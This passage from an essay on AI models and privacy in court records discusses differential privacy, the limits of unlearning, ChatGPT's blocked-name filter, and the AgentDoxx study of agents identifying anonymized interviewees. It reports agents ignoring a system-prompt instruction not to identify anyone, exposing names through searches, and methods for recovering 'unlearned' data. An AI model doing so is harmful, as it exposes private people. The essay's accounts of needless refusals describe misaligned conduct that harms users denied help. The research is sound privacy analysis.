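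These limits are worst cases, and a model may learn much less than they allow. Google looked for memorization in about a million samples of training text and found none, but most of those samples probably appeared only once or a few times. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, an open training corpus. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly. Two models trained without differential privacy completed more: 10.9% for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is close to VaultGemma in size. VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer passages than either, so differential privacy seems to reduce memorization of widely copied text but doesn't prevent it.

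Sinha and McKenna suggest protecting each user instead of each sequence when developers know which data belongs to whom. For court records, the equivalent would be to treat everything about Nora as one record. The guarantee would then cover all of it, but a developer would first have to find every text about her, including the pseudonymous ones. Many of those texts also describe Paul and their son, so the records would overlap.

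### What VaultGemma lost

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

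The VaultGemma paper concludes that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. The gap is proportionally largest on trivia, which makes sense because many trivia answers appear in few documents.

When VaultGemma hasn't learned a fact, it tends to make something up instead of acknowledging the gap. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and automatically checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training ended before the Wikipedia articles were written. The automatic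 checker often disagreed with human raters, but in a separate comparison of models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy, people also found more unsupported claims in the private model's output.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, over 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, the model learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them. These thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, which learned a good deal at ε = 2 because it spread the noise over very large batches. But they illustrate the danger for Brandl, since a model could learn of a widely repeated arrest but not of the dismissal, which appears far less often. For someone who was never arrested, differential privacy may slightly increase the risk of an invented arrest.

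### Is public text safe to leave unprotected?

Google could have avoided most of this loss by pretraining normally on web text and applying differential privacy only while fine-tuning on private data, as many researchers do. *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) objects to calling such models "privacy-preserving".

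Their main example is a real man, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 could complete because he had once included it in a report to the government. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with ε = 0.1, a very strict privacy setting, and promises that its model is private. Peter types his name and the model supplies his number. The company can only reply that his data wasn't in the dataset it had decided to protect. GPT-2's training data also included a long chat about sensitive political topics, whose participants never chose to publish it and probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it.

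Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that a model adds to the harm done by whoever put the information online, because it spreads the information much further. They compare this to doxxing, which hurts people even if every detail was already on the web. Justice Stevens made much the same point about rap sheets. The three researchers also doubt that companies could solve the problem by explaining the guarantee better, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy and would have to know which of their data counted as public.

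This argument is mainly about what companies may promise, and it is convincing on that point. A law firm that fine-tunes a chatbot privately on its own files protects its clients but not Nora, whose case the model may have been trained on during pretraining. The researchers suggest pretraining on data that people have agreed to share, or on highly curated sources such as Wikipedia. These remedies suit court records less well, because even an opinion that a judge has edited carefully can describe a stillbirth.

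### Unlearning

If a court seals Nora's file after a developer has trained a model on it, the developer can try to make the model unlearn it. This often doesn't fully remove the information, and it also weakens the model's recall of similar texts, as it did in the Hubble experiments.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes removing knowledge from suppressing it. A model with suppressed knowledge no longer gives the information in response to ordinary prompts, but its weights may still hold it. Most methods that use gradient updates, the same kind of small weight changes used in pretraining, only suppress knowledge.

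Several experiments support that view. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt, so that it emphasized certain key words. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measured how unlearning had changed a model's internal activity and used the difference to bring back forgotten answers. This requires access to the weights, which anyone has with an open model.

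Newer unlearning methods do better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that after unlearning with several older methods, a model quickly relearned the deleted text when researchers trained it on that text again. The paper's method, DareU, slowed relearning but did not match retraining the model without the text. Relearning is a good measure of what the model retained, but it is an unlikely attack because anyone who can do it already has the text.

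Unlearning may also be hardest where people need it most. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) starts from the premise that densely connected knowledge is harder to remove cleanly than an isolated fact. If that is right, Brandl's arrest, which 200 stories connect to his town and employer, would be harder to remove than a fact from a single court opinion.

Suppression may be enough when a landlord types a plain question into a company's chatbot, but it is a poor substitute for filtering when the model is open. The Apertus team also points out that a developer must know exactly which texts to remove, so someone would have to show the developer the sealed file.

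### Four options for a court corpus

A developer with several million court documents can leave them out, replace private people's names, train with differential privacy, or use them unchanged.

| Option | What the model learns about law | Nora's hospital stay | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion | Little about how courts apply it | Absent, unless another page mentions it | Also removes records that clear people |
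| Pseudonyms | Nearly everything | Present, but without her name | Software misses some names |
| Differential privacy | Common rules, few unusual cases | Almost unlearnable from one sequence | Weaker model, more false statements |
| No filtering | Everything | Probably not memorized from one copy | No guarantee, and no reliable way to undo it |

Exclusion is the safest choice for Nora but a bad one for Brandl, because it removes the record that his case was dismissed and leaves the newspaper stories about his arrest. It also loses the most legal knowledge, which people who can't afford a lawyer would miss most.

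Training without filtering is more defensible than it may seem, because a large model barely retains a text that appears once among trillions of tokens, and a developer could remove duplicates and add the Goldfish loss with almost no reduction in the model's ability. But some private people's cases attract dozens of articles and rewrites, and a developer can't easily tell in advance which ones the model will reproduce. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them.

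Differential privacy offers the only formal guarantee, and it lets a model learn legal rules, which recur in thousands of opinions, much better than the facts of a single case. It is not yet practical for a general chatbot. It makes more sense for a court or law firm that fine-tunes a small model on confidential files, especially if each client's file counts as one record.

For most court text, pseudonyms are the best compromise. A model can learn the same law from a custody opinion that refers to "the mother", as long as the names of judges and well-known precedents stay in. The replacement shouldn't be a realistic name, since calling Nora "Anna Miller" would attach a psychiatric history to every real Anna Miller. Software will miss some names, but deduplication and the Goldfish loss would make the model less likely to reproduce them.

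The developer would also have to replace names in news stories. If it replaced Brandl's name only in the court records, the model could still connect him to the arrest but not to the dismissal.

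## When models decline to discuss a named person

Replacing names in a training corpus leaves the original records on the web, where a chatbot with a search tool can still find them. A developer can still protect people when the chatbot answers, by training the model to decline some requests, giving it written instructions, or adding an output filter. The EDPB's draft would require an output filter for special category data. Such filters can be crude, as OpenAI's early attempt at blocking names was.

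### "David Mayer" and the other blocked names

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, reach the name and stop with an error message. 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt also triggered the error, even in the middle of a conversation. The names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Willison (2024) lists three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

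The error affected only the ChatGPT apps. Companies that used OpenAI's models in their own products did not encounter it, so the models could evidently produce the names and separate software was cutting off the answers. The software seems to have matched the text of a name regardless of whom it referred to. One suspected target was the adventurer David Mayer de Rothschild, but ChatGPT discussed him as "David de Rothschild", and he denied asking for his name to be removed, according to ZME Science.

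OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI had fixed that name but several others were still blocked. OpenAI didn't explain how the others came to be blocked. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* collected theories from the time, including erasure requests under the GDPR and a militant who had used "David Mayer" as an alias.

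Complaints about false statements are a better explanation for some of the names. In 2023 ChatGPT described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Willison reports that Hood settled with OpenAI out of court. Turley wrote that ChatGPT had defamed him.

A block makes some sense for a developer that can't reliably correct its model. It stops true and false accusations alike, and it would have stopped the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. But it also stops ChatGPT from explaining that Hood was the whistleblower, and it affects everyone who shares a blocked name. A news report copied by the AI Incident Database (2024) gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. The report also notes that someone could keep ChatGPT from reading a web page by adding a blocked name to it.

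Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it, so it does more harm when the name is common. Hardly anyone else is called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer. The method therefore suits people with rare names, who are also the easiest to find with an ordinary search. The 2024 blocks covered only OpenAI's own apps, so they would not have affected a tenant-screening service that used the same model.

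### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

A blocklist treats every question about a name alike. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, makes finer distinctions. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to reveal private or sensitive details about anyone, even if they are already on the web. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the models should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm, with citations where possible.

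This is a root-level rule, so neither a user nor a company building on the model can override it. A tenant-screening company couldn't make the model disclose Nora Veldt's hospital stay by instructing it to.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who asks how to contact the mayor of Toronto. The model should give the mayor's office phone number but not the personal one, and refusing to give either number is a violation. Refusing to list real estate agents in a Texas town is also a violation. When a user asks for the home addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone at a company called Acme, the model should withhold those details but still help with the business partnership the user wants to propose.

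None of these examples involves a court file, an arrest or an obituary. The rule clearly protects Nora's medical history, since it rejects the argument that anything public is fair to repeat. It works less well for Justice Blackmun's example of a candidate for Congress recently convicted of tax fraud. The conviction is public, but disclosing it would certainly harm the candidate, so a model that applied the rule literally could hide it from voters.

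OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "care" includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. That could help Nora, who is affected by the landlord's conversation but isn't part of it.

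Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI now gives exposing private personal information more prominence among the things root-level rules exist to prevent. Mowshowitz dislikes that change because it comes with less emphasis on physical harm. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The older privacy examples have the same problem, since hardly anyone would argue for giving out Social Security numbers.

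Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgment. It lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, alongside others such as access to information. Violating privacy is not among the few things it absolutely prohibits. The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

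Anthropic's approach handles Blackmun's candidate better, because a model that weighs values can take the voters' interest into account. OpenAI's is easier to check. If ChatGPT told the landlord about the hospital stay, Nora could point to the sentence in the Spec that it had violated, whereas Anthropic could defend almost any answer as a reasonable balance. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

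### AgentDoxx: telling an agent not to identify anyone

Wen and Li's AgentDoxx tests how well such an instruction works when a model can search the web. They had first tried to identify people in 1,250 anonymized interviews that Anthropic had published. They found 43 matches that were consistent across repeated runs, but could not tell whether those were right or how many people they had missed, so they needed interviews whose subjects they knew.

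They therefore chose 822 people who had taken questions on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and often link to pages about themselves. One model extracted facts from those pages, and another wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work, describing employers and publications without naming them. Other models then looked for leftover identifiers, which human reviewers removed. When 30 people tried to tell these interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

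The researchers asked 15 combinations of model, reasoning setting and search access to name each interviewee. Those with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers removed any results from r/IAmA. The five best combinations each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees correctly.

Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified 15–28% of the people without search. In about half of Kimi K3's successes with search, it used the tool to check a guess, searching for the right name before any result had shown it. When the researchers reran those interviews without search, it still got 81% of them right. In most of the rest, the name came from the search results, and without search it got only 25% of those right. Removing the search tool would therefore protect people the model has memorized little about, but not those it can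 already identify from memory.

These rates would be lower for ordinary people, because everyone in the test had publicized their work. Even within this group, the configurations on average confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because an employer and research topic together identify one professor, while a film has a large cast.

Wen and Li then compared several defenses on 143 of the interviews, using 12 configurations. At least one configuration had already identified each of these people, so accuracy started higher than in the full test.

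| Defense | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar identifiers with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model flagged as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the AI agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

The instruction worked best on average and left the interviews intact, but its effectiveness varied widely between models. It was also a line in the system prompt, the text a company gives a model before the user's first message, so it protects people only from agents whose operators choose to include it. Someone who runs an open-weight model writes the system prompt and can leave the instruction out.

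| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Interviews where its searches still found the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting | 95.1% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

Llama 4 Maverick, the oldest model in the table, ignored the instruction almost completely. Across all 12 configurations, the models still named somebody in 727 of 1,716 answers, and only about 370 of those included the right person. Most of the wrong names came from the older models and from GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting. So an agent that ignores a privacy instruction can expose a stranger as easily as the person in the interview.

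### Why silence isn't the same as privacy

In the other 989 answers, the models withheld the name. The searches had already returned it in 37% of these, and in 58% the model still described the person in detail, including occupation, employer and field of research. In one answer, the model withheld the name of a biochemical engineer but gave two institutions and an unusual job title, which would be enough for most readers to find the person. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0% for accuracy but gave this kind of description in nearly every answer.

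A model can expose a name while searching even if it leaves the name out of its answer. In one case, an agent made eight searches, two of which contained the person's real name, received eight pages that mentioned it, and then returned an empty answer. By then, the search engine company had received a query linking the name to the interview. The agent's operator may also keep a log of the searches and results, which an employee could read or a court could demand.

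The agent could also act on what it found. Suppose Nora's landlord asks an agent to rank his two applicants. The agent reads the custody opinion, ranks Nora second, and gives her income as the reason. A filter checking the answer for medical details would find nothing, yet she may have lost the apartment because of her hospital stay. Wen and Li didn't test such decisions, but their results show that an agent can have the information even when its answer appears to respect her privacy. They recommend checking what an agent retrieves as well as what it writes.

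Finally, a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose one rental applicant in ten has a damaging court record, and a chatbot declines to discuss 90% of the applicants who have one and 5% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 applicants, it declines to discuss 90 with a record and 45 without, so a landlord who meets a refusal can conclude there is a two-in-three chance of a record. If the chatbot declined to discuss every private person's legal history, whether or not they had one, the landlord would learn nothing from a refusal, and the chance would stay at one in ten. Blocking particular names had the same flaw as selective refusal, since the error message led reporters to look for what each person had complained about.

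### Do models know what is appropriate to share?

Always refusing is simple, but both developers want their models to take context into account. Several benchmarks, most based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, test whether models can do this.

ConfAIde, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced in 2023, first asks models to rate whether a flow of information meets people's privacy expectations. Later tests put a secret into a story or meeting transcript and check whether the model reveals it to the wrong person. In situations where people wouldn't reveal private information, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%.

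Even the ratings are unstable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, gave ConfAIde's 98 short scenarios to GPT-4o mini and six versions of a small open model, Tulu 2. They measured how far each model's ratings were, on average, from the average ratings in a survey of people. Most of the models differed from people on many scenarios. In a larger set of questions about smart devices, the Tulu models' ratings often changed when the researchers reworded the question, and every model's ratings changed somewhat when they only reordered the answer options. If larger models behave this way too, two landlords could get different answers about the same tenant because they phrased the question differently.

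PrivacyLens, by Yijia Shao and colleagues (2024), tests both what an agent does and what it judges to be right. The agent might have to write an email using files that contain a friend's secret. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%. The models did better when the researchers asked them whether sharing the information would be acceptable. AgentDoxx found a similar gap between what models say and what they do.

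All these models are old, and training can narrow the gap. In 2025 Guangchen Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on about 700 invented examples, rewarding them for including the details a task needed and leaving out those that didn't belong. The trained models also leaked less on PrivacyLens, which suggests that what they learned applied beyond the examples.

It is less clear whether this training would help with court records. Almost everyone agrees that an email to a colleague should leave out a friend's secret, so the researchers know which answer to reward. But people disagree about whether a landlord should learn of an old conviction, so someone would have to choose a norm before a model could be trained to apply it consistently.

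### One sentencing order, four requests

The following invented order shows how much the right answer depends on what the user wants.

> In *State v. Lena Marsh* (March 2016), the defendant, a dental nurse, pleaded guilty to forging two prescriptions for painkillers. She became dependent on them after her former husband broke her wrist. The court imposed eighteen months' probation with treatment. She now lives with her sister in Harlow Falls.

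A journalist asks how judges in the county sentence people who forge prescriptions. The chatbot should use the order freely, along with as many similar orders as it can find. Marsh's name is irrelevant here, but the injury and the addiction may explain a lenient sentence. If the journalist needs to check the source, the chatbot can give the case number, which the journalist can use to find the name with a little more effort.

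A landlord asks a chatbot whether Lena Marsh has a criminal record. The conviction is real and public, and a landlord may have some legitimate interest in it, but the court order also mentions an addiction and a history of abuse that are none of his business. The chatbot should decline and suggest a tenant-screening company. That costs the landlord money, but if he rejects Marsh because of the company's report, he has to tell her, and she can dispute any mistakes.

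Suppose a woman's former husband asks a chatbot where she lives. The chatbot should refuse to name her town, and it should not mention that she lives with her sister. That detail would be harmless if a landlord read it, but it would tell a former husband who has visited the sister's house where to find her. A filter that looks for street names would miss it, and so would a model that judged each detail without considering who might read it. If the former husband has a lawful reason to reach her, such as delivering legal papers, the chatbot can refer him to the court or a lawyer.

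Marsh herself asks what the order contains and whether she can have the conviction expunged. She has the strongest claim to an answer, but the chatbot can't tell whether it is talking to her or to her former husband. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model may summarize or reformat a document the user has uploaded, even if it contains private information, because the user already has it. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets back a table of names and phone numbers. A link or a title isn't enough, since the model would then be fetching the private text itself. So Marsh can upload her copy of the order, and the chatbot can explain it and help her draft a petition.

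She still cannot find out what the chatbot would tell other people about her. She could ask the developer, which can check her identity, but the Canadian investigation found that a developer may struggle to match a court record to the person who asks.

The chatbot can give all of these answers without believing what users say about themselves. It gives the journalist sentencing data that would do Marsh little harm whoever had it, and it gives her address to nobody, including Marsh, who already knows it. Justice Stevens reasoned similarly that a rap sheet released to a reporter is available to everyone.

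### When to decline

Anthropic's suggestion to imagine everyone who might send a message can be written as a rule. Let q be the share of users who would misuse the answer, B the benefit to each of the others, and H the harm from each misuse. Answering does more good than harm if (1 − q)B > qH, or equivalently q < B / (B + H).

Giving out a private person's home address usually has little benefit, because most honest users can contact the person some other way. If a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an honest use does good, the chatbot should decline once more than about one user in 1,000 is dangerous. For sentencing patterns without names, the harm from misuse is close to zero, so the chatbot should answer even if many of the users have bad motives. The numbers are guesses, but the comparison shows why a developer can reasonably refuse a request that nearly everyone makes innocently.

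B and H should count only the difference the chatbot makes. If the landlord can easily find the conviction on a court website, the chatbot adds less harm by mentioning it, but still saves him the effort of searching, which practical obscurity depends on. If a tenant's lawyer can't afford a commercial database, a refusal hurts her more than it would hurt a large firm.

Declining too often also harms people, though they are less visible than someone like Nora. A reporter who can't get an answer about a judge's record may drop the story, and the teacher with a student called David Mayer has to sort the list by hand. Developers have more reason to worry about disclosure, which leads to complaints and lawsuits, so they will probably err toward refusing. OpenAI helps counter this by counting needless refusals as violations of the Spec. A refusal should also cover as little as possible, as in the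 Acme example, where the model withholds the private details and helps with everything else.

It remains hard to decide who counts as a public figure, and a person's status can change. Suppose Marsh runs for the school board in Harlow Falls, and a voter asks about her past. Her conviction is now relevant to some voters, but her broken wrist and her sister's home are not. OpenAI's usual test for a public figure is whether the person has a Wikipedia page, and few school board candidates have one. A chatbot that relied on that test would keep treating her as a private person long after the election.
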